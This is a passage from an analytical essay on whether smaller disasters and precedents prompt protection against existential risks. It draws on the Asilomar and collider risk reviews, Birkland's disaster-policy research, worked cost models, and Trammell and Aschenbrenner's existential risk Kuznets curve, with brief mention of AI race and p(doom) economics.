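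The Apollo quarantine depended on more than calculation. Biologists had warned that astronauts might bring back microbes from the Moon that life on Earth had no defence against. NASA built a special laboratory in Houston and isolated the crews of Apollo 11, 12 and 14 for about three weeks after they left the Moon, while scientists exposed animals and plants to Moon dust. It ended the practice when they found nothing harmful. The laboratory was a tiny part of a programme that cost taxpayers about $25 billion, and the quarantine confined only the astronauts and some support staff. NASA also relaxed the precaution where it became inconvenient. The safest way to contain any microbes was to lift the sealed capsule onto the recovery ship with the astronauts still inside. NASA considered this too risky for the crew, so they climbed out at sea, and any lunar microbes in the cabin could have escaped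 when the hatch opened. The quarantine also had some precedent, since health officials had long isolated travellers to keep diseases out.

Asilomar is the best example of people giving up something they wanted. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread, although no such accident had happened. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for potentially more dangerous experiments. The safeguards included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The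 US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these recommendations in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated.

The scientists who proposed the pause delayed their own research for months in a competitive field. But laboratory workers had caught diseases from microbes before, so biologists had some relevant experience. They feared an outbreak of disease, which people might well have survived.

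Particle colliders are the clearest case of a threat with no harmful precedent. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, some people asked whether it could produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. This would require several unlikely things to be true of physics, and physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against it convincing. Two groups also pointed to cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in space. If such collisions easily made killer strangelets, the Moon would not have survived for 4.5 billion years and astronomers would see stars being destroyed.

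Dar and colleagues used the stars to calculate that the chance of a quick catastrophe during the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million. They concluded that it would be safe to run it for 500 million years, but Kent points out that this does not follow. That is 50 million ten-year runs, over which their limit would allow one expected catastrophe. Busza and colleagues, who used the Moon, at first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that description after Kent objected, and their revised calculation gave a limit of 1 in 100,000 under the most cautious assumptions. With 6 billion people alive, that would still allow 60,000 expected deaths. These are upper limits, so the true risk could be far smaller or zero. Even so, Kent argues that consistency with the rules for radiation would require a risk below about 1 in 10¹⁵ per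 year.

The review cost little, and the collider went ahead. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to approve it again after the reassurances changed. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, commissioned its own reviews before it started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, and they also found no danger.

### Would direct argument work if protection were expensive?

A defender of Baum's position can say that these cases prove very little. In two of them, a few physicists did calculations and the project continued. In the other two, a small group accepted weeks or months of inconvenience. Everyone who had to be persuaded understood the science or worked for an organisation that did. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost taxpayers up to $400 billion over ten years, and most taxpayers are unfamiliar with the research on pandemics.

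The experts also had a stake in the answer. Compton was helping to build the bomb, and Brookhaven chose the physicists who reviewed its collider. Kent does not think scientists in this position should decide what risk the public will bear. He recommends agreeing on how much risk is acceptable before anyone proposes a particular experiment, studying the danger long in advance, and including experts who have nothing to gain from the project.

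The best reply is that the precautions were easy to adopt because people argued for them early. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments that worried Berg, and there was no biotechnology industry to lose money from a pause. If biologists had waited for an accident, they would have been trying to restrict a technology that companies and patients already depended on. Few people had to be persuaded, and the same is true early on of some other dangerous technologies, because only a few people can build them and those few can decide to wait.

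Ordinary people may be easier to persuade than the objection assumes. In a survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, participants rated reducing the risk of extinction as more important to fund than other areas of government, including education and health care. Their average rating was 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equally important, though they were not asked to pay for it. Arguing early also does not help against nuclear weapons, which several governments already have and do not want to give up.

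## The view that precedents help only under certain conditions

Baum expects smaller dangers to prompt a good deal of protection against larger ones, while Wiener expects them to prompt too little. Political scientists who study disasters have mostly found that the results vary. One disaster leads to a strict new law, while a similar disaster elsewhere leads to nothing. On this view a precedent only creates an opportunity, and whether anyone uses it depends on other factors.

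### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of such opportunities in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it, he divided policymaking into three separate streams. In the problem stream, people come to see something as a problem the government should deal with. In the policy stream, experts and officials work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. In the politics stream, elections and pressure from interest groups change what politicians are willing to do. Occasionally a *policy window* opens, and for a short time advocates can combine a recognised problem, a ready proposal and willing politicians.

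A disaster mostly affects the problem stream. An oil spill, for example, can make people notice the danger of spills, but somebody still has to write a law. Public attention often fades before anyone can draft a good one, so advocates who start work after the disaster may be too late.

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. Congress had been deadlocked for fourteen years over a law on cleaning up oil spills. Public anger about the spill ended the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

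### Why earthquakes changed more laws than hurricanes

Thomas Birkland examined the Exxon Valdez spill in *After Disaster* (1997), which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He studied *focusing events*, sudden, harmful events that the public and politicians learn about at almost the same time. He expected the attention an event received to depend on the damage and deaths, the number of people affected, the news coverage, the number of groups that spoke up about it and those groups' views of existing policy.

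The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 had less concrete results than the oil spill. Unlike the spill, it did no damage that everyone could see, and Americans were already bitterly divided over nuclear power.

Attention to a disaster does not guarantee that anyone learns from it. To detect learning, Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) looked for changes in how people understood an issue, in laws and regulations, and in political alliances. As one measure of whether learning was possible, he checked whether the New York Times discussed causes and policy or only the size of the event. Of 345 stories about earthquakes between 1990 and 2002, 210 were not about a particular earthquake, and many of those discussed the science or the danger of future earthquakes. Only 13 of 376 stories about hurricanes were not about a particular hurricane. News coverage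 is an indirect measure, since officials can also learn from engineers.

Testimony to Congress followed a similar pattern. Birkland (2005) reports in the lecture slides *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* that witnesses on hurricanes talked mostly about disaster relief whether or not a hurricane had just struck. Witnesses on earthquakes did so only after a particular earthquake, and otherwise talked mostly about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage.

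The laws differed too. California required safer school buildings after the 1933 Long Beach earthquake, and it passed laws on fault zones and hospitals after the 1971 San Fernando earthquake. Two laws it passed in 1986 followed the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, so Californians sometimes learned from disasters elsewhere. Birkland found that only one hurricane, Andrew, had a comparable influence on state law. It struck Florida in 1992 and exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes.

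He gives several reasons for the difference:

- Earthquake scientists and engineers formed a large professional community that pressed for a national programme. The community of hurricane experts was small.
- Nobody can warn people of an earthquake days ahead, so they have to prepare in advance. People can evacuate before a hurricane.
- Large earthquakes struck California repeatedly, while the effects of hurricanes were scattered.
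- California had more capacity to put lessons into practice.
- Engineers can make buildings resist earthquakes. Reducing hurricane damage depends on restricting where people build, which is generally unpopular.

Because earthquakes and hurricanes differ in all these ways at once, the comparison cannot show how much each difference mattered.

Even for earthquakes, prevention had to compete with relief, which brings politicians larger rewards. Birkland reports that between 1988 and mid-1996, the main federal grant programme for reducing future damage spent less than 2% of what the government spent on general disaster relief. Communities could get these grants only after a disaster.

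### Seven conditions

These studies and the arguments of Baum and Wiener suggest seven conditions under which a precedent is likely to lead to protection against a larger threat.

1. *The two dangers share a cause.* Moderate and great earthquakes both happen when rock slips along a fault. After the San Fernando earthquake, California began mapping its active faults, and the maps also show where some larger earthquakes could happen.

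2. *They share a remedy.* Engineers used research on the blast effects of nuclear bombs to improve how they built for earthquakes. The two dangers have different causes, but a building has to withstand sudden forces in both.

3. *People blame the right cause.* After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, many local boosters played down the danger of earthquakes and preferred to talk about the fire that followed. A city that blames fire will improve its water supply and may leave its buildings too weak for the next earthquake.

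4. *A proposal is ready.* According to Anderson, Albright and colleagues, in *Learning from Crisis*, Birkland found that many of the policies adopted after September 11 were older ideas that their supporters had repackaged. An idea can be ready without being good, so advocates of a poor measure can benefit from a disaster as well.

5. *A lasting organisation owns the task.* In 1997 the US disaster agency, FEMA, started Project Impact to help communities reduce damage before disasters. Supporters credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle from an earthquake in 2001, but the Bush administration cancelled it that year. This was easy because FEMA's director had created the project without a law. The national earthquake programme, which Congress had established by law in 1977, survived.

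6. *The remedy still works at the larger scale.* A levee that keeps out ordinary floods can fail in an extreme one. Birkland, like Yudkowsky, warns that such works can give people a false sense of security.

7. *Enough time remains.* The national earthquake law came 13 years after the Alaska earthquake of 1964, which had prompted the first ideas for a national policy. If a larger disaster has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens during a 13-year delay is about 3%. If the yearly chance is 5%, it is about 49%.

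A shared cause, a ready proposal and a lasting organisation mainly affect how much effort people make and for how long. A shared remedy, the right scale and enough time affect whether that effort reduces the larger threat. Blame affects both, because people may do nothing if they consider a disaster an act of God, and may work hard on the wrong problem if they blame the wrong company.

The conditions for effective protection are stricter. Protection can result without a shared cause, as it did from the research on bomb blasts, but public support cannot make a low levee hold back a high flood. Effort against one danger can also weaken protection against others. After September 11, the government made FEMA part of the new Department of Homeland Security and turned its attention to terrorism. Birkland concludes that by the time Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, FEMA was less able to respond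 to natural disasters than it had been in the 1990s.

### Recent evidence on disasters and policy

If a disaster only creates an opportunity, a worse disaster should not reliably lead to better policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 85 countries. Governments had rated their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk from 1 to 5. The researchers compared how these ratings changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with how frequent and severe each country's disasters were in the earlier period, relative to its own history. Most countries reported progress, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters generally reported no more than the rest, and often slightly less.

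Ratings changed by very different amounts even in countries with similar experiences. Deaths from natural hazards were about 2.5 times the long-term average in Chile and 3.3 times in Japan. Chile's rating rose by 0.85 points, while Japan's barely changed, perhaps because Japan was already well prepared. The conditional view predicts such differences, though the study does not show which conditions produced them. Governments may also have rated themselves too generously, and an eight-year period would miss a reform as slow as the American earthquake law.

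The worst disasters may even delay prevention. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing disasters?*, model a government that has to divide a country's output after a climate disaster. What remains for people to consume is:

C = (A − δD)K − m − r

K is the country's capital and A is what each unit of capital normally produces. D is 1 if a disaster happens and 0 otherwise, and δ is the disaster's severity. The government spends m on limiting climate change (mitigation) and r on rebuilding. A disaster makes voters more worried about the climate, so they want more mitigation. But it also reduces output and raises r, so each euro spent on mitigation is harder to spare. If the damage is severe enough and politicians care little about the long term, the shortage of money outweighs the extra worry, and mitigation spending falls.

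Galanis and colleagues illustrate this with a series of storms that struck Western Europe within 35 days in 1990. Concern about global warming rose most in the countries that lost the largest share of their GDP. Yet over the next decade, the four countries with the most unusual number of disasters that year averaged 0.303 fewer mitigation laws each than other Western European countries, or little more than one law across all four. Galanis and colleagues say this difference does not rule out other explanations. If their model is right, a larger precedent will not necessarily produce more protection, particularly when rebuilding and prevention compete for the same money.

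American state legislatures gave COVID-19 plenty of attention but made few lasting improvements. Anderson and colleagues found 373 pandemic-related public health bills from 2020 to 2022, of which the states enacted 68. Only a handful of those would help states respond better to another outbreak, for example by making more data available. Several states restricted their governors' emergency powers or banned vaccination requirements, which the researchers count as a loss of preparedness. Supporters of those laws would say the lesson they learned was that governments had gone too far. The study ends in 2022, so it could not include slower reforms.

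Other recent work is also discouraging. *Do natural hazard events and disasters trigger political and legislative change?* (Ricart Casadevall, 2026), a review of research on natural hazards and the production of food and fibre, reports limited evidence that disasters led to political or legislative change. Governments typically reviewed their policies or reorganised responsibilities. Disasters may also be attracting less attention. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compares Google searches for six hurricanes before the pandemic, six during it and six afterwards, and finds that interest fell significantly during the pandemic and stayed lower. With so few storms in each group, differences between the storms could explain part of the fall.

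### Predictions to check against the cases

A list of seven conditions can explain almost anything once the outcome is known. Someone can say that a proposal was ready if protection followed a disaster, and that it wasn't ready enough if protection didn't follow. Research on crises often has this weakness. *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* (Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti, 2026) reviewed 86 studies and found that only 35.5% of the cases in them came with a definition of a crisis. It also criticizes scholars for relying on interpretations made after the event.

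They found changes to policy measures in 85% of the studies they reviewed, which seems to contradict the results from the 85 countries. But they had searched for articles about crises and policymaking or policy change, and researchers are more likely to write about a crisis that changed something. Nohrstedt and colleagues also counted the countries where nothing happened, so their study is better evidence of how often disasters lead to reform.

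To reduce the risk of hindsight, one can check each condition without looking at whether protection followed:

| Condition | How to check it independently | Prediction if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Compare how the two dangers arise | Concern about the smaller danger will not spread to the larger one |
| Shared remedy | Ask what the measure would do in the larger event | Spending will rise without reducing the larger threat |
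| Right cause blamed | Compare public explanations with technical investigations | New rules will leave the real cause in place |
| Proposal ready | Look for a detailed proposal from before the event | Governments will pay for relief and order reviews, but adopt little prevention |
| Lasting organisation | Look for a legal duty, permanent staff and a regular budget | The effort will shrink once attention fades |
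| Works at larger scale | Test or model the measure under extreme conditions | Small losses will fall while the larger threat remains |
| Enough time | Compare how long the measure takes with how soon the threat could arrive | The measure will probably come too late |

The conditions for effectiveness are partly true by definition, because a remedy that fails in the larger event gives no protection from it. They are useful only if people can judge beforehand whether they are met, as engineers can for a levee. The conditions for motivation are claims about politics that could more easily be wrong. For example, if governments often adopted strong measures that nobody had worked out before a disaster, a ready proposal would matter less than Kingdon thought.

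A ready proposal should also matter less for a continuing harm, such as air pollution, than for a sudden event. People breathe polluted air every day, so advocates who miss one chance to pass a law can try again while the harm is still visible, but an asteroid explosion or a nuclear crisis may hold public attention only briefly.

None of the seven conditions covers the political willingness in Kingdon's account. Willingness is hard to check independently, because people tend to infer it from the fact that politicians acted. Organised opposition is easier to observe, and a disaster can strengthen it. Stanford Law School's *After Fatal School Shootings, Campaign Cash Surges—and Congress Stays Stuck* reports that when a fatal school shooting occurs within two months of an election, contributions from groups that favour gun safety rise by more than 900%, but those from groups that support gun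 rights rise by more than 2,800%. A measure that threatens a group able to respond in this way may fail even when all seven conditions hold.

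## How much protection would effort sized to smaller losses buy?

A society can meet all seven conditions and still do too little, because they concern only whether a smaller danger leads to any protection against a larger one. People who consider only the smaller losses will stop paying for protection once the next measure costs more than the smaller losses it would prevent, even if it would also make extinction less likely. How far short they fall depends on how the two kinds of loss compare and how quickly additional protection becomes more expensive.

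### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that e units of protective effort cost

ce²/2

so that each further unit costs more than the one before. Each unit prevents smaller losses worth B_s. It also reduces the expected loss from an all-or-nothing threat, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, by B_L. One more unit costs about ce, so the society should add effort until ce equals the benefit of a unit:

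best effort = (B_s + B_L)/c

effort if only smaller losses count = B_s/c

With c = 1, B_s = 2 and B_L = 8, the best effort is 10 units. A society that counts only smaller losses makes 2 units of effort, a fifth of that amount.

Those 2 units are the cheapest. They cost 2 and prevent losses worth 20, for a net gain of 18. Ten units would cost 50 and prevent losses worth 100, for a net gain of 50. A fifth of the effort therefore brings 36% of the net gain, but the society has only a fifth of the protection it should have against the all-or-nothing threat alone.

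How much protection the society gets depends on the cost formula. If e units of effort cost ce³/3, it makes 45% of the best effort, because even people who count every loss soon find more effort too expensive. If e units cost ce^1.5/1.5, it makes only 4%. Other measures can't be scaled. A government either builds an asteroid telescope or doesn't, so if the smaller asteroids justify the cost, it gets the same protection even if it ignores extinction. Baum's view works best for measures like this.

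### When some measures fail at the larger scale

If only a share k of the effort works against the larger threat, the society still makes an effort of 2, but the best effort falls to (B_s + kB_L)/c.

| Share of effort that works against the larger threat | Best effort | Effort made | Effort made, as a share of the best | Reduction in expected loss from the larger threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 2 | 20% | 16 |
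| Half | 6 | 2 | 33% | 8 |
| A quarter | 4 | 2 | 50% | 4 |
| None | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0 |

As fewer measures work at the larger scale, the society's effort gets closer to the best level, but its protection gets worse. In the last row, its effort on these measures is exactly at the best level but does not make the larger threat any less likely.

Such a society needs a different measure. Suppose that r units of refuge cost r²/2, and that each unit reduces the expected loss from the larger threat by 8 but does not reduce smaller losses. The best choice is to build 8 units, which would reduce the expected loss by 64, but a society that counts only smaller losses would build none.

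### How much of the harm comes from rare events

In the example, the larger threat is four times as important as the smaller ones. Whether that is realistic depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they become larger. Losses are *heavy-tailed* if very large ones, though rare, are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Epidemic death tolls are heavy-tailed, unlike human heights. Some epidemics kill thousands of times as many people as others, but nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

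Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disaster ten times as deadly happens a fifth as often:

| Deaths | Average time between disasters | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 years | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 25 years | 4,000 |
| 1 million | 125 years | 8,000 |
| 10 million | 625 years | 16,000 |
| 100 million | 3,125 years | 32,000 |
| 1 billion | 15,625 years | 64,000 |

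The largest disaster accounts for half of all expected deaths but has less than a 1% chance of happening in any given century. Someone who lives for a hundred years has a slightly better than even chance of seeing a disaster that kills a million people, and will probably see nothing worse. If a society counted only disasters of up to a million deaths, it would count 15,000 of the 127,000 expected deaths per year, or 12%. With the cost formula ce²/2, it would make 12% of the right effort.

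More generally, if the chance of a loss greater than x is proportional to x^−a, then losses in each tenfold range cause 10^(1−a) times as much expected harm as those in the range below. In the table, a is about 0.7, so the harm doubles at each step. When a is greater than 1, the harm shrinks at each step and most of it comes from smaller disasters, though the losses may still be heavy-tailed. Posner's asteroid figures fit this pattern. His ten-kilometre asteroid strikes about 400 times less often than his two-kilometre one but would kill only about four times as many people, because deaths can't exceed the world's population.

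It is hard to tell which pattern applies to a given danger, because the historical record contains so few of the largest events. Small errors in estimating how quickly disasters become rarer as they get deadlier matter a great deal. If a disaster ten times as deadly happened an eighth as often instead of a fifth, disasters of up to a million deaths would account for 38% of the expected harm instead of 12%.

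### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

In these examples the benefits of protection are fixed, but people may pay more for safety as they become richer. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner proposed that the risk of existential catastrophe might therefore rise and then fall. This is the *existential risk Kuznets curve*, named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a curve of the same shape for inequality.

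Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the argument with a simpler model. They describe danger by the hazard rate δ, the chance per year that a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. If X is the sum of the hazard rate over all future years, the chance of long-run survival is e^−X. A constant hazard rate, however small, makes X infinite and a catastrophe eventually certain. Humanity can survive in the long run only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough to keep X finite.

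Their formula for the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄A^α x^β

A is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume. They consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but risky process. Consumption is therefore C = Ax, and x = 1 means no safety effort. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard rate, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it.

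For example, let α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. If people instead keep consumption constant and put all the new capacity into safety, x halves and so does the hazard rate, because 2 × ¼ = ½. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so a society can always become safer by giving up growth in consumption. Without this assumption, a catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

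### Why long-run survival requires γ > 1

An imaginary planner chooses x each year to make people's lives as good as possible, giving future years less weight than the present. The planner's willingness to pay for safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When consumption is C, one more unit is worth C^−γ. With γ = 1.5, people who consume four times as much get an eighth as much benefit from one more unit.

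Once the planner has started to pay for safety, the best policy satisfies

C^(1−γ) = βδv

where v is the value of civilisation's future. The left side is what people would gain if they consumed slightly more, in proportion to what they already have. The right side is what they would lose through the extra danger. If γ is greater than 1, the left side shrinks as people grow richer, while v approaches a ceiling because no amount of consumption can make life better than a certain level. The hazard rate δ therefore has to fall. With γ = 1.5 and v near its ceiling, each fourfold increase in consumption leads the planner to accept half as much danger.

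If γ is less than 1, extra consumption stays so valuable that the planner never gives up enough of it to keep lowering the hazard rate, which settles at a constant level above zero. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. The sum of 1/t over all years is infinite, so a catastrophe is still certain eventually. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ > 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic studies that support a value above 1, though the studies concern ordinary choices about work and investment.

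They illustrate the model with a simulation that uses γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2 and δ̄ = 0.00012. Technology starts at A = 2 and grows by 2% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 2% a year. Year 0 could stand for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 for the present. In the simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year at present, rises until about year 100 and then falls. The chance of surviving indefinitely from the present is about 65%.

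That number depends on guesses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the present hazard rate to match a figure in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics, and they chose a peak near year 100 partly to make the graph clear. With their parameters, the hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Most of the 35% chance of catastrophe therefore comes after the peak, and only about 3 percentage points come in the 25 years before it.

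### The years before safety effort begins

The planner in the simulation makes no safety effort until about year 100, because people are still poor enough that extra consumption matters a lot to them, and the first unit of sacrifice reduces the danger only a little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this potentially unappealing, since real spending on existential safety began while the risk was probably still rising. They also describe a variant in which the first small sacrifice is extremely effective. In that variant, the planner spends something on safety from the start, and the risk still rises before it falls.

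The model leaves out smaller disasters. If it included them, people would pay for some protection before the threshold date, and any of that protection that also worked against extinction would be spillover. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this happens in reality. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think the full effort was much larger, partly because regulation also has costs and because many programmes are meant to reduce smaller damage as well.

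How much this early effort would achieve depends mainly on β. Suppose smaller dangers persuade people to give up 1% of their consumption for measures that also work against extinction. With β = 2, the hazard rate falls by about 2%. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner also estimate β from a programme that Shulman and Thornley propose, which would cost about 0.06% of world consumption over a decade and remove about 5% of the risk. That implies a β of at least 87, at which the same 1% sacrifice would cut the hazard rate by more than half.

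With a β that high and the other parameters unchanged, the planner would also start paying for safety in the first year of the simulation. The lack of early effort in the illustration therefore results from its low β and is not a good reason to think early protection is a waste of money. But the higher figure is only as reliable as Shulman and Thornley's assumption about what their programme would achieve. There is no good figure for AI either. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard rate.

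### When losses are a share of consumption

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck also study what a society would pay to avoid catastrophes, but they treat a catastrophe as a proportional cut in consumption, such as the loss of a third. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, wealth then has no effect on the share of consumption that people would give up for protection. A richer society would lose more, but only in proportion to its consumption.

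To illustrate the difference, suppose γ = 1.5 and consumption is measured in units where life is only just worth living at a consumption of 1. Someone faces either a 10% chance of losing half their consumption this year or a 10% chance of dying and losing the whole value of the year. The table shows the largest share of consumption they would give up to remove each risk.

| Consumption | To avoid a 10% chance of losing half | To avoid a 10% chance of death |
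|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 17% |
| 16 | 8% | 41% |
| 100 | 8% | 72% |

The effort that economic losses motivate would therefore fall further short of what the larger threat deserves as a society grew richer. In this example, a society that has experienced only economic losses would pay about half of what protection from death is worth at a consumption of 4, a fifth at 16 and a ninth at 100.

This is less of a problem if the smaller danger kills people. Richer people will also pay a larger share to avoid an ordinary epidemic or polluted air, because they have better lives to lose. A smaller danger that threatens lives should therefore motivate more protection as a society grows richer, while one that only costs money may not.

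### How far the analogy with pollution goes

Economists have long argued that pollution follows an *environmental Kuznets curve*, rising as a country industrialises and falling once people are rich enough to prefer cleaner air to more goods. Trammell and Aschenbrenner based their hazard formula closely on one that Nancy Stokey used for pollution in 1998. In both models, a society makes no effort at first and starts to reduce the pollution or hazard after it crosses a threshold.

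People can't perceive a hazard rate the way they can smell smoke and see which cities have the worst of it. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, a society has about a 95% chance of getting through the next 50 years unharmed, and if it is 0.2% a year, about 90%. At either rate, most societies would see nothing happen. The planner can respond to a rising hazard rate by knowing the formula. Real people would have to learn about the danger from research or be protected by measures they adopted for other reasons.

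A country can also live through its most polluted years and clean up afterwards, as many rich countries have done with much of their air, but humanity might not survive the period when existential risk is highest. In the simulation, about a third of the possible futures from the present end in catastrophe, even though the planner never makes a mistake.

For these reasons, the fall in pollution in rich countries is weak evidence that existential risk will fall as well. It shows that richer people will pay more for safety from a harm they notice. The existential risk Kuznets curve also requires that they pay for safety from a harm they have never experienced, or that the measures they do pay for protect against that harm too.

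### Shulman's objection and Trammell's reply

Carl Shulman, who later wrote the cost-benefit study with Thornley, objected that the 2019 version of the model leaves out most of the problem because it has one planner deciding for the whole world. Such a planner would spend nothing on fighting nuclear wars, so there would be no nuclear arsenals. The planner would also have learned enough from SARS and other coronaviruses to stop COVID-19 early. In reality, even the largest countries are a small part of the world, and politicians care about their own careers and terms of office. Governments also spend money on dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are.

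Philip Trammell agreed that poor coordination matters but thought impatience matters more. By his estimate, the United States would be willing to pay perhaps ten times as much to reduce existential risk if it cared as much about the rest of the world as about itself. If it cared as much about future years as about the present, it would be willing to pay many orders of magnitude more. A single planner for the whole world removes the coordination problem but not the impatience, because the planner in the model still discounts the future.

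Shulman answered that patience can make rivalry worse, because people who care about the distant future also care who controls it. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, for example, some scientists argued for a preventive war to avoid permanent totalitarian rule. He thought the danger to people alive today already justifies plenty of spending on safety, so cooperation between existing governments would bring nearly all the benefit. Trammell accepted the point about arms races but was tentatively more worried about companies and regulators that tolerate mistakes for profit.

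Trammell is right that a country which ignores the distant future leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. But Shulman's objection is about spending that adds to the danger, which Trammell's reply does not address. In the formula δ = δ̄A^αx^β, a society can spend its wealth on consumption or safety, but not on weapons. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes rivalry by modeling companies that race to build artificial general intelligence. In this model, giving each company more resources always brings the expected arrival date closer, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on which side of a cutoff the companies are on.

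Poor coordination also changes the earlier example. Suppose the smaller losses, worth 2 per unit of effort, all fall on one country that makes up 5% of the world and counts only 5% of the larger benefit of 8. The country makes an effort of 2 if it ignores the larger threat, and 2.4 if someone persuades it that the threat is real. The best effort for the world is still 10.

This supports Baum, since protection against losses at home is most of what such a country would pay for anyway. It is also a problem for anyone who, like Wiener, hopes to argue for the rest directly. Even a successful argument adds only a fifth to the effort, unless countries agree to share the cost or people care about more than their own country's losses. Appealing to the smaller danger isn't enough either, because the country stops far short of 10 whichever reason it acts on.

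Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of this criticism in the 2024 paper, saying that their conclusions apply only to the extent that governments eventually balance consumption against safety as the planner would. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument implies that governments today are far from doing so. It also implies that patience would matter much less if they did.

### Thorstad's objection

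The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the existential risk Kuznets curve, though he considers it the best argument that humanity is passing through a temporary period of high risk. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, his main complaint is that the early model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Consuming less would reduce pollution, but it would not remove the knowledge of how to engineer a virus.

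Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model withstands this criticism because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. They also interpret x more broadly, so that a society can lower it by banning a dangerous process or paying for vaccines as well as by consuming less. This answers the objection as Thorstad stated it. But the assumption that β is greater than α, meaning that sacrifice can always outweigh the danger from new technology, remains in doubt. They assume this because survival would otherwise be impossible, which is not evidence that it is true.

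The danger may also come from developing a new technology, in which case it depends on how many risky experiments people carry out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, as opposed to state risk, which comes from living with existing technologies. For example, the feared ignition of the atmosphere by the first atomic bomb was a transition risk, while nuclear arsenals pose a state risk every year.

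The distinction matters for their claim that faster growth usually makes long-run survival more likely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth may raise the risk in each year but also shorten the wait until people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety. This works for state risk, but the effect is small. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year jump in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. For transition risk, faster growth can raise or lower the chance of survival, because the same experiments still take place, only sooner.

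The new version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) keeps the Kuznets curve and concludes that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. It also says, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments. The safest rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as existing technologies pose any danger.

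Smaller accidents are more useful against state risk, because people can respond to a false alarm or a laboratory leak while the larger danger continues. If one experiment could destroy civilisation, smaller accidents would be useful only if they happened in weaker versions of it first.

### What a planner would pay to avoid extinction from AI

Growth can also be a reason to accept danger, since a dangerous technology might make people enormously rich. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a planner would accept for the growth that very advanced AI could bring, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. They find that avoiding it is worth a great deal of money even if the probability of extinction is low. If people can't eliminate the risk, the planner may prefer not to build the technology at all.

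The reason is the same ceiling on the value of consumption that allows survival in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. With γ = 1.5, and consumption again scaled so that life is barely worth living at 1, someone who consumes 16 has three-quarters of the best life that consumption can provide. Unlimited wealth would improve their life by at most a third, so they should refuse to gamble for it if the chance of death is more than 25%. For someone who consumes 100, the limit is 10%. Growiec and Prettner's result can reverse only if extra consumption can improve life without limit, and even then the planner would pay a remarkable amount for safety.

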